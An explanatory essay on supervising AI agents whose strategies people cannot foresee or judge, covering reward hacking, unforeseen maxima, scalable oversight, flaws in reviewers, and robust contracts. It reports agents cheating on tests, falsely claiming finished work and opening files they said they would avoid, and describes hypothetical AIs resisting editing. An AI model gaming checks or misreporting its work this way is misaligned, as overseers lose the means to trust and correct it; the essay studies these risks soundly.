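# Overseeing AI strategies that people cannot foresee or evaluate

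## What the problem is and the terms it needs

An AI system that plans over many steps may reach its goal by a route that nobody responsible for it had thought of. Often a person who sees the route can tell whether it is acceptable. In harder cases, the person lacks the knowledge to judge it even with a full description. How to supervise AI under these conditions is a long-standing question in AI safety, which studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Researchers were writing about it in 2016, when the most impressive systems played board games and video games. The question has since become practical, because companies now give AI systems long assignments and let them work largely alone.

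### Agents, rewards and reward hacking

Systems that work this way are called AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, defines an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks adaptively, use tools and act on its surroundings to pursue goals, with little or no human oversight. An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it does during one task. A strategy is a course of action over one or more steps, whether or not the agent has written it down as a plan.

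Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries something, receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase the total of present and expected future rewards, so it can learn to do something that earns nothing now but leads to a larger reward later. In chess, the rules determine the reward, but most work has no such rules, so developers use substitutes such as automatic tests, people's ratings, or a second model that predicts those ratings.

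The overseer is the person, team or other AI system that judges the agent's behaviour and can reward, correct or stop it.

The trouble starts with these substitutes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess. Such a robot could collect its reward by closing its eyes. If its designers had noticed that cleaner offices use up more bleach, and had rewarded bleach consumption, it could pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks something well stops tracking it once people or machines aim at the measure itself. In AI, scoring well on the measure while doing something the designers would not want is called reward hacking.

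Current agents do this often. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult assignments and planted an opportunity to cheat in most of them. Average cheating scores across ten categories of task ranged from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok 4.7. A low score shows only that an agent passed up the planted opportunities. The study also shows that no list of forbidden acts can define cheating, because whether an act is cheating depends on what the user expects, and users rarely spell that out. For example, consulting a published proof is sensible when a colleague wants a theorem proved but is cheating in a test of the agent's own ability.

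In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on a training method, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use "multi-step reward hacking" for cases where getting a high score takes at least two actions, none of which would have produced it alone. They expect it to be harder to catch than a single bad action, partly because there are many more sequences to consider and partly because an early step can undermine the means of checking a later one.

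### The option nobody listed

In an invented example, a hospital asks an AI agent to cut the recorded waiting time in its emergency department, which is 60 minutes. Before switching the agent on, the staff try to predict what it will do. They think it might add staff, which would cut the wait to 40 minutes, or introduce telephone triage, in which a nurse sorts cases by phone before people travel, which would cut it to 45. Both would be good for patients, so the staff let the agent go ahead. The agent instead starts the clock when a doctor first sees the patient's file, rather than when the patient arrives, and the recorded wait falls to 5 minutes. Patients wait as long as before, and they are worse off because a department with a recorded wait of 5 minutes can't justify hiring more staff.

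| Strategy | Who considered it | Recorded wait | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | Staff and AI | 60 minutes | None |
| Telephone triage | Staff and AI | 45 minutes | Better off |
| Extra staffing | Staff and AI | 40 minutes | Better off |
| Start the clock later | AI only | 5 minutes | Worse off |

The option set of a person or AI is all the strategies they are able to consider. Here, the staff's option set has three strategies and the agent's has four. An unforeseen strategy is one in the agent's option set that the agent's overseers did not consider beforehand.

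Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an article from an online collection of explanations of AI alignment, puts the difficulty in semi-formal terms. Let U be the measured score and V the true value, meaning how good the result is by the lights of the people who set the task. Let N be the options those people considered and M the options the AI searches. E[U | π] is the score to expect if the AI follows option π. There is an unforeseen maximum when all of the following hold:

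- Within N, the option with the highest expected score is π₁.
- People rightly expect π₁ to do good: E[V | π₁] > E[V].
- M contains π₁, but it also contains an attainable option π₀ that is missing from N and scores higher: E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁].
- π₀ yields much less true value than π₁, or does outright harm.

In the hospital example, U is the negative of the recorded wait, so shorter waits score higher. Extra staffing (π₁) scores −40, and starting the clock later (π₀) scores −5.

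The staff judged the options in front of them correctly. Across their three entries, a shorter recorded wait goes with better care, so the measure looks sound on that evidence. The connection fails only at the fourth entry, which they never examined. They would have learned nothing new by checking the measure more carefully against the same three options.

Experts can fall into this too. Arbital gives the example of Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who proposed in a 2009 talk that the best goal for an AI would be to keep improving how far it can compress the data from its senses. He expected this to lead to science and art, since a good theory packs many observations into a few laws. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied from the audience that the AI would do better by building a device that encrypts long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Until the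 key arrives the strings look random and hardly compress at all. Afterwards they shrink to almost nothing, and the gain is enormous. Nobody built either system, so the exchange shows how a clever person can miss an option and cannot show what an actual AI would choose. (Why people miss such options, including the pull towards ones they already like, is a subject in itself.)

The last condition on the list is separate from the others, and it is easy to forget that it can fail. Suppose the agent had noticed that patients lose half an hour because blood samples wait for a single courier, and had rearranged his rounds. The recorded wait would fall to 30 minutes and patients would be treated sooner. Nobody on the staff had thought of this change, yet it would beat every strategy the staff had listed, by the true measure as well as the recorded one. An unforeseen strategy may therefore be excellent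 or harmful. The best-known good surprise is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which experts at first took for a blunder. Go, however, has a perfectly specified reward. Where the reward may be faulty, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a high-scoring strategy that people cannot follow could be a real discovery or an exploit of the fault, and people may be unable to tell which.

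### Foreseen, recognisable, or beyond judging

How much an overseer can do depends on what the overseer knows and when they know it. If someone on the hospital staff had foreseen the strategy involving the clock, a rule that the wait starts at the front door would have dealt with it.

The strategy in this case was unforeseen but recognisable. Nobody predicted it, but any nurse who reads the one line about the changed clock knows immediately that it is no improvement. The overseer needs a way to show the strategy to somebody before it does damage, which can be hard when that line is one of thousands in a trajectory.

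There are also strategies that humans cannot evaluate, meaning that people could read a complete description and still fail to predict the results. The usual example is an air conditioner. Someone in the tenth century who was asked how to cool a house might give good answers, such as building in a cooler place or leading a stream through the living room. But an exact drawing of an air conditioner would give them no reason to expect cold air, because the design relies on electric motors and on a relation between pressure and temperature, and nobody at the time knew about either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, which sets the same example a century later, calls an agent "strongly" uncontainable when it can use facts people don't know to form strategies that people could not recognise in advance as successful.

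Switching the machine on would show whether it cools the room, but not whether the fluid in the pipes is poisonous. An overseer who worries about irreversible harm wants to know that before anyone switches it on.

Superior skill makes an AI unpredictable. If you could foresee every move of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play at least as well as it did. But Arbital notes that a program less capable than a person overall can still surprise people if it searches a part of the option set that they find awkward to explore. Unpredictability also depends on the task. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a much more intelligent player could not surprise them with a new opening. Running an emergency department is much more complex, which leaves room for surprises.

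### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the general name for work on this problem. It refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable when people cannot check an AI's work unaided. Researchers have used the term with two different emphases.

Amodei and colleagues describe a designer who knows the right objective, or has some way of evaluating it, but lacks the resources to evaluate it often. A user who spent hours inspecting the office could say how well the robot had cleaned it. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so training relies on signals that are quick to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. Scalable oversight then means getting safe behaviour despite limited access to the true objective. For example, the hospital could follow a sample of patients with a stopwatch and use the recorded figure only in between.

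In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. They want supervision that keeps working after AI reaches broadly human-level performance. Their concern is the overseer's ability, since more time does not help an overseer who does not understand what the agent did. The overseer has to get reliable information from the AI itself, which may be mistaken or deliberately misleading.

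The two definitions describe different problems, and people disagree about which will become serious first. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, argues that the central case is an AI that takes a great many actions, each of which a person could assess given enough time. An overseer has limited time for each action and could miss a dangerous one that is too subtle to detect in that time. The post grants that for sufficiently subtle actions there is no practical difference between being slow to assess and being impossible to assess, because checking one would take more effort than the whole project. Farquhar and colleagues look further ahead, to AI whose failures people cannot reliably detect and whose plans they cannot anticipate. Both views could be right, one about the next few years and the other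 about what follows. For now, the evidence favours the view that limited time is the main problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They argue that the volume of work threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

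Several proposals use AI to help the overseer. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge, often a person, decides between them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate among the main techniques, along with giving the weaker overseer more computing power. It cautions that these techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses such protocols in production.

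### Judging the result and judging how it came about

An overseer can look at an agent's output, which is what it delivers, or at its process, which is how it arrived at that output. In the hospital example, the monthly figure is an output, and the trajectory behind it, including the change to the clock, is part of the process. An overseer who sees only the 5-minute figure will think the agent did well.

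In one test that Phan and colleagues built, an agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, while a file containing the coordinates lies in another folder. A correct answer looks the same whether the agent used the clues or opened the file, so the researchers judge the trajectory. They also had reason to look at actions and not just stated reasoning, because in a protein-design task Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs, then opened the file in its next command.

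Checking an AI's outputs is sometimes enough to oversee it. A commenter under *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative* observes that with a maze-solving AI you can check where it ends up and how fast it got there, since no particular turn matters and side effects are unlikely. In mathematics, however, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work in which supervising each step of a model's reasoning gave better results than supervising the final answer alone. Supervising each step works well where each step has an answer somebody can verify, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that open-ended agent work often has no such answers.

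Approval is a score that an overseer gives an action before seeing any of its consequences, based only on how useful the action looks. A nurse asked to approve the later clock would reject it, and the tenth-century householder would probably reject the air conditioner. Examining the process instead of the output would not help the householder either, because he could watch a craftsman fit every pipe without understanding the machine any better.

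Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding of AI research instead of examining the research itself. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask those responsible to explain it without AI assistance, much as a student defends a thesis. If nobody on the team could, development of that piece would stop until somebody could. The explanation would have to show a thorough grasp of the design and of how the implementation behaves, but it would not have to cover the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what is generally understood in the industry.

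## Why people overlook strategies that an AI may find: the arguments

The staff of the hypothetical hospital missed one of four options. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who found the flaw in Schmidhuber's proposal, has written at length about why people miss such options. His arguments rely mostly on imagined machines, and they range in strength from close to arithmetic to guesses about human psychology.

### People look for options they like

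When people are asked how an AI might produce more smiles, they think of ways to make people happy. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* points out that regular doses of heroin would produce more smiles, and so would turning all matter within reach into molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky argues that people, without noticing, search for ways of reaching the goal that they would also like, rather than for whatever scores highest on the stated goal.

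Schmidhuber's compression goal shows how much this can matter. Suppose an AI's sensors deliver a million bits per second. Compression cannot save more bits than arrive, so the AI can gain at most a million bits per second. Yudkowsky's encryption device achieves almost all of that gain, because when the key arrives, the AI can replace the whole record with the key and a short note that the message was all ones. Science would yield far less, because an AI watching an experiment receives some noise that no theory will ever compress, along with regularities that it could already compress. The AI also gains the most when the device's output fills its sensors, which leaves no room for science or art.

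None of this is difficult for an expert on compression. Arbital suggests that Schmidhuber never generated the idea because it was weird and appealed to him less than art and science did. Yudkowsky did think of it, so someone looking for loopholes could find it. That fits the explanation, but it is a single anecdote, and Yudkowsky may have had more practice. The article on weird alternatives presents its psychological explanation as a guess. It refers readers who doubt that these oversights are dangerous to the main argument first, since you should show that people are wrong before you explain why.

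If the guess is right, overseers can ask one team member to look for the highest-scoring option that everybody would hate. The hospital staff might well have found the clock this way. But according to Arbital, people attached to a noble goal may not accept that the bad option is a problem even after somebody points it out.

### The highest score tends to lie at an extreme

The smiley faces come from an exchange with Bill Hibbard, who suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile. *Edge instantiation*, a 2016 article on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the case to explain why the best-scoring option so often looks strange. With a fixed amount of matter, smaller faces allow more of them, so an AI that maximises the number of smiling faces will make each one as small as it can. Nothing in the goal keeps them at a normal size. The article credits Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, with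 the general observation that if you maximise some features of a solution, the features you left unconstrained tend to go to extremes. For example, maximising human safety alone would drive human freedom to zero.

This claim is stronger than the claim that instructions are ambiguous. An AI that maximises the number of smiling faces makes an odd choice every time, whereas one that picked at random among the things that count as smiling faces would do so only sometimes.

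Capping the score may not help. Suppose an AI scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Pouring in four buckets works with probability 99.9%. Building many helper machines that keep pouring, in case something removes the water, works with probability 99.99%. An AI that maximises its expected score chooses the helpers, even though they flood the building.

The designers could instead build an AI that accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. Flooding the building still passes that test, so a single component that favours some plans over others, such as a planner that selects plans taking up little disk space, could lead the AI to choose it. This step is weaker than the earlier ones because it shows only that a flood remains possible. The claim that some component of a complicated agent will favour one is the article's conjecture.

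The argument assumes that a score omits something people care about and that an AI optimizes hard for it. Arbital mentions agents that imitate what a particular person would do next, which have no reason to go to extremes. Today's agents are a mixture, because developers first train them to imitate human text and then apply reinforcement learning. In the hospital example, the worry is reinforcement learning, because an agent that searched harder than the one that started the clock late could leave the clock off and record a wait of zero.

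### Banning one option leaves a similar one next in line

Once the staff discover the trick with the clock, they can ban it by measuring the wait from when patients reach the front door. The agent might then ask ambulances to queue outside, so that patients reach the door later. The ban removes one option but not the agent's reason for choosing it, and the next-best option may be almost the same.

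Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a longer story of this kind about an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It moves on to cocaine, then to research on a drug that is not on the list of penalised drugs. The programmers ban all forced drugging by the AI, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it. After further bans, it considers paying people to administer the drug, and then an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. The programmers block that too, and the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. It seems to behave well until it becomes capable enough to resist further editing and discovers that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

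The story depends on three conditions. First, the AI must choose actions for their consequences, so that its reason for choosing heroin is also a reason to choose similar actions. Second, the setting must be too complicated for people to list all of those actions. Third, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because somebody who bans the centre square can check every other square. Chess meets the second condition, because nobody can check every move, but it fails the third. Its rules define winning exactly, so programmers don't need endless patches to tell the program what good play is.

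Human behaviour provides some support. When a law bans a profitable practice, people who expect no penalty for evading its spirit often switch to something that barely complies. A commenter under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes an early example from AI, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which played a naval wargame and several times found a strategy close to one that a rule change had ruled out.

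As a remedy, the post proposes having an AI infer the general rule behind specific prohibitions. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and then a red one. Instead of adding a prohibition for each colour, the owner could have the robot infer that it should leave vases alone. The hope is that enough examples about vases, cats and paintings would let an AI work out prohibitions that nobody had given it, such as one on imprisoning small children. One commenter finds this plausible because trained networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is simpler than any rule about what those people value.

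The owner needs the AI to follow the rule as well as infer it. An AI can state a prohibition correctly and still break it, as Claude Opus 5 did in the protein-design test.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to the framing in a comment on Arbital's article. He agreed that telling an AI to maximise one thing, with special penalties for the bad ways of doing so, looked doomed, so he expected reasonable people to build something else, such as agents guided by human approval. Yudkowsky answered that approval-guided agents would probably maximise something too, once somebody worked out the design in detail. This disagreement recurs in almost every reply to these arguments.

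### Options that appear only after testing

Testing an AI does not remove the need to imagine what it might do later, because a test shows only what the AI does with the options it has at the time. If the AI gains a harmful option after development, it can behave well in every test and then switch to that option.

Arbital observes that this has the same form as the unforeseen maximum, except that the options available during development take the place of the options that people considered. The two situations feel quite different to overseers, because with an unforeseen maximum they have reasoned that the AI ought to behave well, whereas here they have watched it behave well, perhaps for months.

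Alignment Forum's *Context disaster* compares the situation to drawing from two barrels. Random draws from one barrel are evidence about later draws from that barrel, but they are evidence about the other only if the two are similar. The argument therefore depends on how similar an AI's options are before and after a change. Those options can change without a leap in intelligence. Suppose the hospital runs a pilot in which the agent can rearrange shifts but can't access the timing software. The agent cuts the recorded wait by scheduling staff better, so the managers give it access to everything. The pilot tested how the agent schedules staff, but not how it would use the timing software.

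### What can be predicted about a better player

A chess player who faces a much stronger opponent can predict who will win without being able to predict the opponent's moves. Suppose the player could guess each of the opponent's moves correctly half the time. The chance of guessing all the moves in a 40-move game would be less than one in a trillion, but the player's prediction of losing might be right 99 times in 100.

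Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, described the first half of this problem in 1993, when he said that writers who tried to imagine a world with superhuman intelligence met "an opaque wall across the future". *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) extends the earlier point about Deep Blue into a general proof that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could predict them could also make them, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which by definition no person is.

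The proof shows only that people cannot predict every decision a superintelligence makes, in every setting, without error. They could still predict its moves at noughts and crosses without being as smart as it is. Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability has roughly this scope, since it concerns precise and consistent predictions, and he allows that statistical prediction can still do better than chance.

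Yampolskiy then concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This does not follow, because you can know that every option open to a system is harmless without knowing which one it will take. Yampolskiy himself quotes a version of this point from Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who argue that people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design. Arbital uses the name Vinge's Principle for the idea that the designer of such an agent has to approve the design without knowing the agent's exact future actions.

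Other writers quoted by Yampolskiy think that a good deal is predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected competing superintelligent agents to behave in some of the ways that economic theory predicts. He also expected the values of whoever built such systems to reveal a lot about the world those systems produced. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics exclude many possibilities, whatever an AI's goals are. Similarly, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that the large-scale behaviour of some physical processes is predictable even though nobody can predict their details without simulating every step.

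Predicting the result, though, helps an overseer only as far as the result covers what the overseer cares about. In chess the result is a win, and nobody minds how the computer got there. The hospital staff could have predicted, confidently and correctly, that a capable agent would reduce the recorded wait, but they would have learned nothing from this about what would happen to the patients.

### Whether some strategies are beyond judging

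The air conditioner in the previous section stands for strategies that people cannot judge even from a complete description. How often an AI would find such strategies depends on how much people already know about the area it works in.

LessWrong lists two main arguments for expecting an AI to find strategies that people overlook. One is that some areas are complicated and only partly understood. Human psychology is the standard example, because the known ways of exploiting it often came as a surprise. The other argument is historical. People in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people in the twentieth, but they could not have worked out the limits of twentieth-century technology. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to know the complete laws of nature.

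One opposing argument is that people understand some areas well enough to be confident about what an AI cannot do there. Chemists have measured the rules of chemical reactions very precisely and know how those rules arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no AI, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. A more speculative argument is that if undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, it would be harder to explain why we see no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations. LessWrong calls this weak evidence, and it counts against only the most spectacular surprises.

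Both sides can be right about different areas. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem "rich" if searching with more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because players can explore it completely, but it becomes rich if the AI is playing a real person, whom it could distract or bribe. A problem with a single excellent solution and nothing that points towards it is not rich either, since an advanced AI may have no better chance of finding that solution than a person has. Most work that people want to give to agents lies between lead and psychology.

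The problem is less hopeless because, under the definition, the tenth-century householder fails to recognise the air conditioner as a solution only until somebody teaches him the physics. He could check some of it with simple experiments before he let anyone switch the machine on. A strategy would therefore remain impossible for people to judge only if they were unable to learn the background, had no time to learn it, or had no teacher they could trust. LessWrong leaves open whether a superintelligence would have abilities that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them at work. If it did, we would be closer to a chimpanzee looking at an air conditioner than to the householder.

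### How search defeats a good reviewer

The arguments so far concern options that people never consider or cannot understand, but oversight can also fail when a competent person reviews every option. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans. A reviewer judges 999 of them correctly but rates the remaining one, which is harmful, above all the others. An AI draws some number of different plans at random, and the hospital carries out the one with the highest rating.

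If the AI draws n plans, the harmful one is among them with probability n/1,000. When it is, it is selected, because no other plan is rated higher.

| Plans drawn | Chance of selecting the harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The reviewer judges 99.9% of plans correctly in every row. Anyone who checked a random sample of these judgments would probably find no mistakes. Searching through more plans makes the outcome worse because it raises the chance of choosing one of the 0.1% that the reviewer misjudges.

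If the reviewer had rated the harmful plan exactly in the middle, choosing the highest-rated of 10 plans would select it with a probability of about 0.002%, far below the 0.1% chance of picking it at random. Search makes harmful plans with middling ratings less likely to be chosen and those with top ratings more likely. The risk therefore depends mainly on whether any of the reviewer's mistakes are among the top-rated plans, which average accuracy does not measure.

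A harmful plan can pass people's checks even if nobody designed it to. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* begins with a malicious superintelligence that constructs a terrible future world that passes every check. The post then notes that the malicious designer is unnecessary, because such worlds are already among the possibilities and a search across all possible worlds for one that passes the checks could find one. Likewise, the reviewer of the 1,000 plans could approve a harmful one even if the AI has no wish to deceive anybody.

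The example is simplified, and real cases can be riskier or safer. An agent that has learned from experience what reviewers like will need far fewer than 1,000 attempts to reach the top-rated plans. But a reviewer who looks again at the winning plan, or asks a colleague with different blind spots, may catch the mistake. An overseer can also restrict how widely the AI searches, though this rules out some good plans too.

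### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this reasoning to a plan that AI companies take seriously, which is to have AI agents research how to make their successors safe. They argue that the plan could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if the agents are not scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of their own.

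Much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory experiment reveals about the behaviour of a future AI. People also have no precise criterion for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but they are good at it. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why reviewers would find errors in such research harder to catch when the author is an AI.

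The first argument concerns optimisation pressure, the mechanism in the example of the 1,000 plans. Training on human feedback teaches an agent to produce research that looks right to human judges. This training removes the errors that judges notice, so most of the remaining errors are ones they overlook.

Agents also make mistakes unlike the ones people make. An agent that builds a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. A reviewer who knew to look for this mistake could fix it quickly, but reviewers look for the mistakes that people usually make.

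Some research may rely on arguments that people cannot follow, which might use unfamiliar concepts or rules of thumb that an AI extracted from more data than anyone could read. A safety argument of this kind would pose the same problem as the earlier air conditioner example.

Finally, many agents may make the same mistakes, because they share training data and often the same underlying model. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all indicate that a new system is safe but share an assumption nobody has noticed. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each paper independently has a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Each paper could pass a careful review, because the mistake is in counting the papers as independent evidence. Bowkis and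 colleagues add that the volume of AI research hides such connections and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.

Science often recovers from bad judgement because later work exposes it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think that AI safety researchers cannot rely on this kind of correction, because they may discover that an assessment was over-optimistic only after a dangerous system has been released.

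Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from developers as evidence that AI systems already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents misrepresent their work under pressure, but not that reviewers fail to notice, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Their claim about errors that people miss is a forecast, and a lack of known cases can't settle it, because we would expect that whether the claim were true or false.

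### Avoiding the contest between planner and reviewer

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, drew a different lesson from examples like the 1,000 plans. In two 2022 posts, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* and *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, he argued against building agents that aim for high ratings of their plans. Such an agent has a reason to look for plans that fool the rater, even if the rater is part of the agent. If designers make the rater more accurate, it still has to withstand every attempt to fool it. Turner preferred agents that care directly about what the ratings are meant to measure. He compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about making plans that his mother would rate as hard work. Only the second child gains by finding flaws in her judgement.

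This reply is right that the table assumes something selects the plan with the highest rating. An agent that doesn't do so may never consider the harmful one. But Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano applies here too: a capable agent that compares plans has to rank them somehow, and some stage of its thinking may then favour whatever ranks highest. Turner would say that an agent that really cared about hard work would not want to search for plans that exploit its own ranking, just as people do not usually try to deceive themselves about what they value. Whether trained systems would turn out like that is an empirical question.

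The other difficulty is producing such an agent. If developers train it by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them, they are rating its work again and may produce the second child. The two children look alike from the outside until they get a chance to fool the mother.

### Letting the labour of oversight grow

Another reply is that people only need to build one AI system that they can trust and that is not much smarter than they are, rather than oversee a superintelligence themselves. That system then helps to build and check a slightly more capable successor, which checks the next one, and so on, so no overseer has to check a system vastly more capable than itself. As AI systems do more work, they produce more that needs checking, but they also supply more labour to do the checking.

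If this is right, the comparison between the tenth century and the twentieth is much weaker. People in the tenth century could not have judged an air conditioner, but each generation in between could judge most of what the next one came up with.

One objection is that small risks compound. If trustworthiness has a 98% chance of surviving each handover, it has an 82% chance of surviving ten handovers and a 49% chance of surviving 35. A defender can answer that the chance need not stay fixed, since each generation may be better than the last at preserving trustworthiness. Critics also doubt that the problems at each stage are similar enough for experience to carry over. For example, stopping an AI from inventing facts may teach developers little about stopping it from flattering its users. Critics compare this to computer security, where programmers have fixed flaws for decades but new features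 keep introducing more.

The four reasons given by Bowkis and colleagues raise a more specific doubt about extra labour, which helps most when the checkers make different mistakes from the author. A thousand copies of one model may check a thousand times as much work and all miss the same error. The chain also needs a trustworthy first system, and people have to establish that it is trustworthy without help from an earlier trustworthy system.

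### Combining evidence about the work and its author

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith gives the most detailed case for cautious optimism. He argues that people nearly always judge an output together with the process that produced it. Most readers of a string theory textbook, for example, cannot check the physics, so they rely on its reviewers and on the reputation of the professors who wrote it.

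The two kinds of evidence also support each other. Suppose a detective believes a suspect, Bob, because his alibi is detailed and consistent. The detective is judging the story, but also relying on a belief that Bob could not invent anything so elaborate. The same story would be much weaker evidence if Bob were a superintelligence. Similarly, a manager may be able to find the bugs that programmers introduce by accident but not the ones they hide on purpose. Checking the code is enough if the manager also has good evidence that the programmer isn't trying to hide anything.

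Evidence about an AI's process has to come from studying how it behaves and, where possible, what goes on inside it. Carlsmith suggests starting with tasks that people can evaluate. If they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. An AI that was deliberately misleading its overseers could pass the same test, so people have to rule out such deception separately.

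He also sets a lower target than many of the arguments above assume. To automate safety research, people need AI systems as good as the best human experts, and checking work at that level is much easier than checking the work of a superintelligence. He has doubts about how far AI assistance can extend human judgement. A large team of casual online workers could probably not evaluate new research in string theory, however cleverly somebody divided the task, and human physicists might likewise be unable to evaluate superhuman physics.

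Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can test by experiment or check with mathematics, because science has a good record there. He is less hopeful about conceptual questions that people can settle only by thinking about them, and he proposes using AI on the testable research first to find better ways of evaluating the rest. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the two are so easy to separate. An agent running an apparently routine experiment still has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous trajectory, and these decisions affect the larger judgement about safety. They also point out that testing on easier tasks is circular, because confirming that good performance carries over to the hard tasks requires the missing ability to evaluate performance on those tasks. They see two possible solutions, a theory that reliably predicts how AI systems carry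 over what they have learned or a better method of judging the hard tasks directly, and they regard both as unsolved.

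## Mathematical results for an overseer who does not know all the options

Some researchers have proved that an overseer can get a guarantee without listing an agent's options, but the overseer has to know something else, such as one action that the agent could certainly take, or how often a trusted person would do harm in the agent's place. The guarantee holds only if that knowledge is correct.

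### Paying for results

Economists have studied delegation to agents who know of more possible actions than the people who hire them do. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) models a principal who hires an agent and sees only what he produces, not what he does. She knows some of his possible actions. He may have any number of others, and she has no idea how likely these are, so she judges each contract by the worst that could happen under it.

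Suppose the principal knows of one action the agent can take, which produces output worth 100 on average and costs him 25 in effort. She offers him half of whatever he produces. The known action would earn him 50 on average, leaving him 25 after the cost of effort, so he will choose another action only if it also leaves him at least 25. Since the cost of effort is never negative, his pay must average at least 25. The principal keeps the other half of the output, so she also gets at least 25 on average, whatever his other actions are.

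The same reasoning works for any share. Let a be the agent's share, y the output of the known action and c its cost. The known action would leave him ay − c, so his pay is at least that much, and the output must be at least y − c/a. The principal keeps a fraction 1 − a of it, which gives her

guarantee = (1 − a)(y − c/a).

| Agent's share | Lowest possible output | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
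| 30% | 16.7 | 11.7 |
| 40% | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 60% | 58.3 | 23.3 |
| 80% | 68.8 | 13.8 |

A small share gives the agent little reason to avoid lazy options, but a large share leaves little for the principal. The formula multiplies out to y + c − (ay + c/a), so the best share makes ay + c/a as small as possible. The product of these two terms is always yc, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best share is therefore √(c/y), which is 50% here.

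Other kinds of contract can fail badly. Suppose the principal pays a bonus of 50 whenever output reaches 50. The agent may have a hidden action that produces exactly 50 with no effort. He would choose it, and the bonus would leave her with nothing. She knows only the least that the agent can expect to earn, and if he is paid a fixed share of output, she can work out a minimum for herself too. Carroll proves that no fixed contract of any shape guarantees her more than the best share does.

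Her guarantee would not improve if she knew that the agent had at most one hidden action, because one hidden action is enough to produce the worst case. She also gains nothing by offering him several contracts in the hope that his choice will reveal what he can do.

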